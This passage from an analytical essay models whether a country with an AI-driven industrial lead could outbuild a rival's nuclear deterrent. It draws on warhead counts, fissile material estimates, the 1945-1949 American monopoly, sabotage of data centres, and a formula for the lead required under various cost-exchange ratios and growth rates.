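Only the American arsenal of the 1950s doubled within one to two years, the time Binder and others expect automated industry to take. But these growth rates reflect what governments chose to build, which may be much less than they could have built. In 1984 American intelligence projected that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but China still had far fewer in 2019. A government that feared losing its deterrent altogether would probably try much harder to expand its arsenal.

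### Fissile material and missiles

A shortage of fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs, may soon limit China's expansion. China reportedly stopped making plutonium for weapons in the mid-1980s. In 2023 it had about 2.9 tons of separated plutonium and 14 tons of highly enriched uranium, which Kristensen and colleagues think may be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

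If China expanded as fast as the United States did in the 1950s, it would have about 1,400 warheads after two years. With material for only 1,000, it would have to stop after 14 months.

China is building two fast-breeder reactors that, by some estimates, could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At that rate, China would need almost nine years to double its present stock. If that stock is enough for 1,000 warheads, the reactors would add enough for about 110 a year. These figures may be too high, since other countries have had serious trouble running such reactors, and China insists that these are for civilian use. China also needs plants to extract the plutonium from used fuel. It began building its third such plant in 2023 and should finish it in the early 2030s.

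Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, denies that a lack of material can explain the slowdown, and cites a 2019 estimate that China had enough material for 3,878 warheads. If that is right, China's arsenal could go through more than two and a half doublings before the material ran out. But Schneider also cites a 2021 estimate of enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 warheads, which fits Kristensen and colleagues' figure.

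Russia and the United States could expand their deployed forces more quickly, because both keep many warheads in storage. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the United States has about 1,700 deployed warheads and 1,930 in reserve. If it fell behind, it could in principle more than double its deployed force without making any new warheads. Russia could also put more warheads on each missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

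New missile types take much longer. Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. The American Sentinel is at least four years late, so the missile it was meant to replace in the mid-2030s will stay in service until at least 2050.

Silos are much quicker to build. China has dug three silo fields with room for up to 320 missiles, and satellite images show one of them under construction between 2020 and 2023. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although it had far fewer warheads. Even an empty silo can help B if A can't tell it's empty.

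How fast B can expand also depends on which production lines are already running. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) examines four American missiles that the US government tried to produce faster after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Output rose most for those the army had been buying before the war. The army had not bought a Stinger anti-aircraft missile for 18 years. Some of its parts were no longer sold, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired. The Pentagon signed a contract for new Stingers within a month of receiving the money in May 2022, but expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

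A would have the same problem, and it would be starting new interceptor production lines while B expanded existing ones. Robots could replace the missing workers, but somebody would still have to redesign and test the missing parts.

### What a rival can do in days

B can protect more of its warheads without building anything. Suppose A could destroy 95 percent of B's 620 warheads before launch, which would leave 31. If B doubled its arsenal, 62 would survive. If B instead dispersed the weapons it already had, so that A could destroy only 80 percent, 124 would survive. To keep 124 without dispersing, B would need 2,480 warheads. That would take two doublings, or five years at China's fastest recent pace.

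Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. If either feared an attack, it could move them onto roads and into shelters, and send more of its submarines to sea, within days. China could raise its readiness especially far, because it stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. SIPRI estimates that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads. Worldwide, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris estimated that missiles on high alert could be launched five to 15 minutes after an order.

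China is also preparing to launch its own missiles before incoming ones land. According to the Pentagon report that Korda analyses, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

A country can keep its forces on alert for decades. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes how the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock until 1968, when it stopped after accidents in Spain and Greenland. It then kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes until the early 1990s. Keeping forces on alert risks such accidents, and it also requires leaders to trust the officers who would hold the weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think President Xi's purge of senior officers makes him unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times.

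Putting weapons on alert and dispersing them protects them from destruction before launch, but not from interception afterwards. B needs decoys or other countermeasures to prevent interception. These cost much less than the defences they defeat, but still take time to design and fit.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States is the only country that has had a nuclear monopoly. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted a little over four years.

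For most of that time the United States had too few bombs to dominate a rival. The Department of Energy puts the American stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

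Four years of production at the 1960 rate would have given the United States about 29,000 bombs during its monopoly instead of 170. The monopoly years therefore don't show what a leader with enormous production would do. The years after the monopoly are a better test, because by then the United States was mass-producing warheads and the Soviet Union still had few.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) | Ratio |
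|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 | 5 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 | 0.8 |

The production-ratio formula fits the middle of this period well. The Soviet arsenal of 1960 was about as large as the American one had been six years earlier, and the American one had been doubling every 1.7 years, so the formula gives a ratio of 2^(6/1.7), or about 12. The ratio later fell sharply because the United States stopped expanding its arsenal. In 1970 the Soviet arsenal was about as large as the American one had been 11 years earlier. The Soviet Union was then further behind in time but much closer in numbers. A would likewise keep its ratio only as long as it kept growing.

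Pimpale thinks the United States was briefly able to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1950s. If so, the United States neither attacked while it had this advantage nor got its way everywhere without attacking. Norris argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. Vaynman and Williams (2005) date both countries' first thermonuclear weapons to 1953 or earlier, although the Soviet Union did not test a full two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955.

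This is one case, and another government might have acted differently. A modern rival would start from a stronger position, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, while China already has hundreds and Russia has thousands. But the Soviet Union caught up when both countries depended on human workers, so the case isn't evidence about a leader whose industry doubles every year while its rival's does not.

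### How much warning the rival would get

The United States learned of the Soviet test from radioactive dust. The Modern War Institute at West Point recounts that American and British weather aircraft collected samples on paper filters in the days and weeks after the explosion. Some senior officials still refused to believe the monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

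The institute doubts that superintelligence would produce any such signal. B might not know that A had crossed an important threshold, and A itself might take time to realize it. Governments have misjudged their rivals' technology before, as the United States did when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

But B could still see an industrial build-up. Pimpale expects a large missile defence to be especially hard to hide, because interceptors in orbit are difficult to disguise. He adds that rivals have responded to such projects in the past, as when the Soviet Union built more warheads because of American missile-defence plans. So even if B missed the start of A's lead in AI, it could still have years of warning before A's defences were ready.

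### Whether the rival would sabotage the build-up

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent might act before that happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They expect a rival to act because the leading state could use its AI to dominate the rival, and everyone would be at risk if that state lost control of it.

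The term *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), coined by analogy with mutual assured destruction, describes a situation in which each country knows that the others can disable its most threatening AI projects, so none tries to race ahead. The measures against a rival's projects escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres. A rival could also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

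A could try to protect its data centres by putting them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. B could interfere during construction. If the estimate is right, A can't quickly make itself safe from sabotage, even with a lead of a year or two.

One of the argument's weaknesses is that B has to know when to act, and the Modern War Institute's point about missing signals applies fully here. B could act too early, attacking a project that might never have threatened it, or too late, when A may already have the systems it needs.

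B also has to risk attacking a nuclear power. Covert sabotage carries less risk, but it may only delay A, and B can't openly threaten to use a method that depends on secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, even though the United States was far stronger than its target in both cases. B would be weaker than A, though it might have more to fear from waiting than the United States did.

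A could also use sabotage, and better AI might improve both its attacks and its defences. Pimpale describes a situation in which each country spends heavily on slowing the other down. He thinks serious escalation is unlikely while the United States and China are roughly level, and more likely once one pulls clearly ahead.

The largest gap in the argument concerns industry. Sabotaging AI development works best early, before A has used its AI to build anything. Once A has thousands of automated factories, B would have to damage a large share of them to gain much time. If A's industry doubles every T years and can rebuild at its usual rate, then:

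time lost = T × log₂(1/(1 − share destroyed))

Destroying half of A's capacity sets it back one doubling time, and destroying 90 percent sets it back 3.3. If output doubled every year, B would have to destroy three-quarters of A's automated industry to cancel a two-year lead. If output doubled every two months, the same destruction would set A back only four months. These figures understate the delay if B can hit something that A can't easily replace, such as its only source of an essential part. But A would probably treat an attack that destroyed most of its industry as war rather than sabotage.

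The two sides could instead agree to stay vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings about fortified data centres. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, and a country with a growing production lead would have less reason to sign a new one.

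### Which side would adapt faster

Pimpale's case depends on A being able to answer each of B's countermeasures faster than B can invent the next. He also thinks a long arms race would favour A more than past races favoured anyone. Earlier races ended partly because both sides faced similar costs, whereas AI would keep lowering A's costs relative to B's. He accepts that B could hold out in the short term, because nuclear weapons are well understood and a country can mass-produce them without advanced AI.

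The Modern War Institute expects any decisive lead in finding or hiding nuclear forces to be brief and hard to recognize at the time. That would hurt A more than B, because uncertainty alone may deter A.

A must also build any answer it designs. Pimpale concedes that building hundreds of thousands of interceptors on time and to a consistent standard depends on manufacturing know-how that people rarely write down and that AI may not be able to supply.

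Suppose B invents a new decoy. A takes three months to design an answer and 24 months to refit 100,000 interceptors, or 27 months in all. B takes 12 months to design its next decoy, four times as long as A's design takes, but only six months to fit it to a few hundred warheads. B finishes in 18 months, before A's answer to the previous decoy is ready. If automated factories cut A's refitting time to six months, A finishes in nine months and B falls behind.

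Better AI alone therefore might not let A outpace B. A would also need fast production. An automated economy probably takes several years to double its energy output for the first time, so B would have its best chance to respond during those years.

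## How the required lead changes with the assumptions

Country A can win a spending contest with country B by starting larger, putting a bigger share of its output into the contest, or growing for longer before B begins. A formula combines these factors with the cost-exchange ratio k to give the lead A needs. The formula is an illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out much that would matter in practice.

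As before, S is A's starting output divided by B's. A gives a share a of its output to the contest, and B gives a share b. Once both countries have automated, A produces S × 2^(L/T) times as much as B, so it spends S × (a/b) × 2^(L/T) times as much on the contest. A prevails on cost only if this ratio is at least k:

S × (a/b) × 2^(L/T) ≥ k

Solving for L gives the required lead:

required lead = T × log₂(kb/(aS))

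The logarithm is the number of doublings A needs before B starts. For example, log₂ 8 is three, because doubling 1 three times gives 8. Multiplying the number of doublings by T gives the required lead in years or months.

The table assumes that A and B start at the same size and give the same share of output to the contest.

| k | Doublings needed | Required lead if T is one year | Required lead if T is one month |
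|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| 70 | 6.1 | 6.1 years | 6.1 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 10 months |

Multiplying k by ten always adds 3.3 doublings. If A starts at half B's size, it needs one more doubling, and if B gives four times A's share of output, A needs two more. If both are true, A would need 6.3 doublings at a k of ten, almost twice as many as in the table.

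A could shorten the lead it needs by giving a larger share of its output to weapons, but this would slow its growth. Suppose a country that reinvests everything doubles its output every year, and one that gives a tenth of its output to weapons grows a tenth more slowly. If k is ten and both countries give 10 percent, A needs a lead of 3.7 years. If A gives 20 percent instead, it needs one doubling fewer, but each doubling takes longer, so the required lead falls only to 2.9 years. B would then also grow faster than A once it had automated, narrowing the gap in output by one doubling every ten years.

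*The Economics of War* (2026) models a second effect, in which military spending takes resources from civilian investment but also prompts innovation. In its simulations, growth is fastest at an intermediate level of military spending. The simulations use values typical of today's economies, so they are a poor guide to what that level would be in a robot economy. But they are another reason to expect that changing a or b would also change T.

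### When one country keeps growing faster

The formula assumes that A and B grow at the same rate once both have automated. If A keeps growing faster, it doesn't need a head start, only enough time. With yearly growth rates g_A and g_B:

years needed = ln(kb/(aS))/(g_A − g_B)

Any lasting difference in growth rates therefore eventually overcomes any value of k. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size that could both grow at 0.8 a year. One saves everything, and the other saves half and grows at 0.4. The first country produces about twice as much as its rival after two years and ten times as much after nearly six. It would produce 70 times as much after 10.6 years.

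The full saver might run out of sunlight before it gains the advantage it needs. By Shulman's figures, the sunlight that reaches the Earth allows about ten doublings, which take the full saver 8.7 years. It doubles twice for each doubling by its rival, so by then it is 2^5, or 32, times as large as its rival. That is less than half the advantage that a k of 70 requires.

A country that reinvests everything also has nothing left for weapons, so it would have to slow its growth when it started to arm. Its rival could start saving more long before then, under the competitive pressure Binder described to Forethought. If a rival that had been saving half switched to saving everything after two years, the ratio would stay at 2.2.

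The country with the early lead may not grow faster. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds that the United States stays ahead while AI mainly assists human workers. When AI produces goods and services on its own, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China gains ground. A chip shortage could prevent that. But if B's production doubled every nine months and A's every 12, the ratio of A's production to B's would fall from 20 to ten in three years.

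Full automation could also weaken a force that now helps poorer countries catch up. A country with many workers and few machines can gain a lot from each new machine, but it loses that advantage once machines can run without workers. The economist Phil Trammell gave Forethought this explanation of why catch-up growth between rich and poor countries might end. B could still catch up by copying, saving more or building more efficiently.

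### Copying

Copying doesn't change the lead A needs, but it limits the lead A can have. If B can never fall more than D years behind, A can prevail on cost only if output doubles fast enough:

longest doubling time = D/log₂(kb/(aS))

Two years is the top of the plausible range for an American lead over China. With that as the maximum lag, and with equal size and shares, output would have to double at least every 7.2 months if k is ten, or every 3.9 months if k is 70.

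Gan's model of copying gives a shorter maximum lag. The gap between the countries stops widening when B's own research and its copying together match A's speed. The lag then settles at:

maximum lag = (1 − B's own research speed/A's speed)/δ

With Gan's copying rate, δ, of 0.106 a month and B's own research at about 13 percent of A's speed, the lag settles at 8.2 months. Output would then have to double every two and a half months for A to overcome a k of ten. If B's own research were half as fast as A's, the lag would be 4.7 months. These figures are for AI capabilities, but factories would probably take longer to copy.

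How long A can pause without being caught also depends on B's resources. In Gan's main example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

Theft could suddenly shorten the lag. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a huge lead in capability is unlikely if nobody can stop well-resourced thieves from taking a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The thief would also need the skill to use and improve the model. B would still have to build factories, even if the theft succeeded completely.

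### The rival's existing weapons

B already has an arsenal. Suppose replacing it would take ten years of B's present spending, and A has to counter all of it within two years of B's automation. If output doubles every year, B's new spending over those two years equals 4.3 years of present spending. A then has to counter 14.3 years' worth of weapons instead of 4.3, which has the same effect as multiplying k by 3.3. That adds 1.7 doublings to the required lead, so A needs about five when k is ten. In this example, what A builds during its lead and what B adds in the same years roughly cancel out.

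Rapid growth soon makes B's original arsenal less important. If A had five years instead of two, B's new spending would equal 45 years of spending at the old rate, and the original arsenal would add only 0.3 doublings to the required lead.

China's 620 warheads equal six and a half years of production at the pace it would need to reach 1,000 by 2030. At its pace in the year to January 2026, they equal 31 years of production. That would add three doublings to the requirement if A had two years to counter them.

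### A slow start and faster growth later

The formula also assumes that A grows at full speed from its first day. In Binder's transition model, growth starts more slowly. With plants running their usual hours, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and 7.7 years to reach eight times its starting level. A would then need a lead of 8.1 years to be ten times B's size on the day B starts.

A shorter lead would be enough if A could wait. With a lead of 4.3 years, the ratio is two when B starts, because A has doubled once. It rises to about 6.5 when B has doubled once, 8.6 years after A automated, and approaches ten after 12 years.

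If growth keeps accelerating, a much shorter lead could be enough. Suppose the first doubling of output takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the American economy. With a one-year lead over an equal rival, A has twice the rival's output for the first three years and four times as much after four years. A reaches ten times the rival's output a little over five years after automating. By then, output is doubling every three months.

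By then A has already doubled between eight and nine times. If it has to stop at ten doublings, the ratio peaks at 19 and then falls as B goes through the same growth. It stays above ten for only about six months. A would have to build its defences, test them and decide whether to trust them almost entirely before that period ends.

This calculation also assumes that A stays a full year ahead while progress speeds up. If most progress after AGI is shared, the flaw that *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* identifies applies here too, and A's lead will shrink before growth becomes fast enough to make the lead decisive.

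Kokotajlo's original estimate that a lead of four months to three years might be decisive can be read as requiring a lead of about one doubling of output. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, according to Forethought, so a 30-year lead is worth about one doubling. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, one doubling takes four months to three years. In the formula, the required lead also shrinks in proportion to T. But a single doubling is enough only if k is at most two. For it to be enough when k is 70, A's better technology would have to make its defences 35 times as cost-effective.

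### Five scenarios

The table applies the formula to five cases. S compares manufacturing output in the China cases and whole economies in the Russia case. The allied case counts American, European and Japanese industry together. No row includes B's existing arsenal or a slow first doubling.

| Scenario | S | k | b/a | T | Required lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against China, today's costs | 0.6 | 70 | 1 | 1 year | 6.9 years |
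| United States and allies against China, defence recognizes all decoys | 1.3 | 8 | 1 | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| United States against China, American defence costs fall tenfold | 0.6 | 7 | 1 | 6 months | 1.8 years |
| United States against China, very fast growth | 0.6 | 70 | 1 | 2 months | 14 months |
| United States against Russia, which spends four times the American share | 15 | 70 | 4 | 1 year | 4.2 years |

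At today's costs and with yearly doubling, even a two-year American lead over China falls almost five years short. The allied case comes much closer to the required lead, but it requires a defence that can recognize every decoy.

In the case with cheaper defences, the required lead is just inside the plausible range. This result depends on American costs falling tenfold while China's stay the same, and on output doubling every six months from the start. If China also had ten years' worth of existing weapons, and the United States had two years to counter them, the required lead would rise to 2.2 years.

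Very fast growth shortens the required lead to 14 months, even if k stays at 70. But the United States would have to complete almost seven doublings before China started, which is most of the doublings possible on Earth. Forethought's researchers also doubt that output could double so quickly soon after AGI. If the technology took years to reach that speed, China would have those years to copy it.

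Russia's small economy gives the United States an advantage of 3.9 doublings, but Russia's heavier spending offsets two of them. If both countries spent the same share of output on the contest, the required lead would be 2.2 years. Russia could fall more than 2.2 years behind if China refused to sell it robots and AI systems.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and ranks the assumptions by how much they affect the required lead. The baseline is two equal countries giving the same share of output, with a k of ten and yearly doubling. The required lead in that case is 3.3 years.

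| Assumption | Range | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-exchange ratio (k) | 0.8 to 1,000 | None to 10 years |
| Doubling time (T) | 4 months to 2.2 years | 1.1 to 7.3 years |
| Start of growth | Full speed at once, or Binder's transition | 3.3 to 8.1 years |
| Rival's share divided by leader's (b/a) | ¼ to 4 | 1.3 to 5.3 years |
| Rival's existing arsenal | None to 31 years of spending | 3.3 to 6.4 years |
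| Starting size against China (S) | 1.3 to 0.6 | 2.9 to 4.1 years |

Possible values of the cost-exchange ratio differ by a factor of more than 1,000. But raising the ratio from 8 to 70, the low and middle values at today's prices, changes the required lead by only about three years.

The required lead is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so the other uncertainties matter more when growth is slow. If output doubled every four months, even a k of 1,000 would require a lead of only 3.3 years. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, each tenfold error in k changes the required lead by more than seven years.

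Starting industrial size affects the required lead least for China, whose industry is broadly similar in size to America's. For a much smaller rival such as Russia, starting size can affect the required lead more than the doubling time does.

### What published models add

The formula keeps k fixed as both countries' forces grow, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio of spending needed to succeed can change with scale. When two armies along a border both double, the attacker may benefit at first because it can concentrate its larger force where the defender is weak. As both armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to cover the whole border, and further growth helps the defence.

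They expect missile defence to behave differently. In a standard model they use for missiles fired at a warship:

average number of hits = Q × N × (1 − P)^r

N is the number of missiles, r the number of interceptors fired at each, P the chance that one interceptor succeeds, and Q the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. If both sides double their forces, r stays the same and the number of hits doubles. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could avoid this increase by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

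A larger arsenal for B slightly raises k, the number of interceptors A needs per warhead. Suppose Q is one, each interceptor succeeds 90 percent of the time, and A wants an average of no more than 0.1 warheads to arrive. A then needs 3.7 interceptors per warhead against 500 warheads and 4.7 against 5,000. A tenfold larger arsenal raises k by about 27 percent, which adds only a third of a doubling.

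The shares a and b wouldn't stay fixed either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarizes Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which each country arms faster as its rival's arsenal grows and more slowly as its own costs rise. If A doubled its output every year while B's stayed level, B could keep pace by doubling the share of output it gives to the contest each year. If that share started at 1 percent, it would reach 32 percent after five years, and B could not keep doubling it much longer.

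B's response also depends on k. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence has a strong advantage, each can deter the other cheaply, while a moderate advantage for offence makes deterrence expensive. In the contest between A and B, the ability to retaliate corresponds to defence, so B needs only a small share while k is high. If A cuts k from 70 to 7, it needs 3.3 fewer doublings, but B may then spend more. If B quadruples its share, the reduction shrinks to 1.3 doublings.

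A poorer rival might instead give up early. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that as a defender's spending rises, an attacker first spends more, then spends less, and finally stops. It compares this with the American-Soviet arms race. If B behaved this way, A could prevail with a shorter lead than the formula gives. But B would probably keep spending long after a hacker would have stopped, because a state that gives up its deterrent may lose its independence, while a hacker who gives up loses only a possible gain.

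Other models use the size of each arsenal instead of the ratio between them. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races can lead to peace and some disarmament to war, because larger arsenals can make each country more certain that it could retaliate. If A can stop 99 percent of B's warheads, an average of six get through from an arsenal of 600 and 60 from an arsenal of 6,000, even if A's production ratio is the same. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that the Intriligator-Brito results depend on questionable assumptions about what deters a nuclear attack. The same problem affects the required lead, because the right value of k depends on how many warheads A's leaders would tolerate.

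Recent models of AI races mostly assume the advantage that the formula is meant to calculate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a number from zero to one, where one means the winner takes everything. Gan assumes that a leader loses its strategic position if a rival overtakes it during a pause in AI development. In one of Gan's examples, a rival secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. Whether the rival's temporary lead would be decisive depends on what the rival could build with it.

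### Winning on cost without disarming the rival

With S at 15, k at eight and equal shares of output, the United States would already meet the cost condition against Russia without any lead in automation. But Russia can still deter the United States. The formula compares only what A and B spend, and A could spend enough in total but still be vulnerable if B changed its forces faster.

Stopping 99.9 percent of warheads instead of 90 percent takes A three times as many shots, which adds only 1.6 doublings to the required lead. But no number of doublings would remove the risk that B has a countermeasure that defeats A's whole defence.

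The formula leaves out sabotage, help from other countries, and ways of delivering nuclear weapons that avoid missile defences, all of which could protect B even if A met the cost condition. It also leaves out discoveries that could help A even without a large production lead. If A learned how to find nearly all of B's hidden launchers and submarines, and B could not hide them again in time, A might threaten B's deterrent without outspending B.
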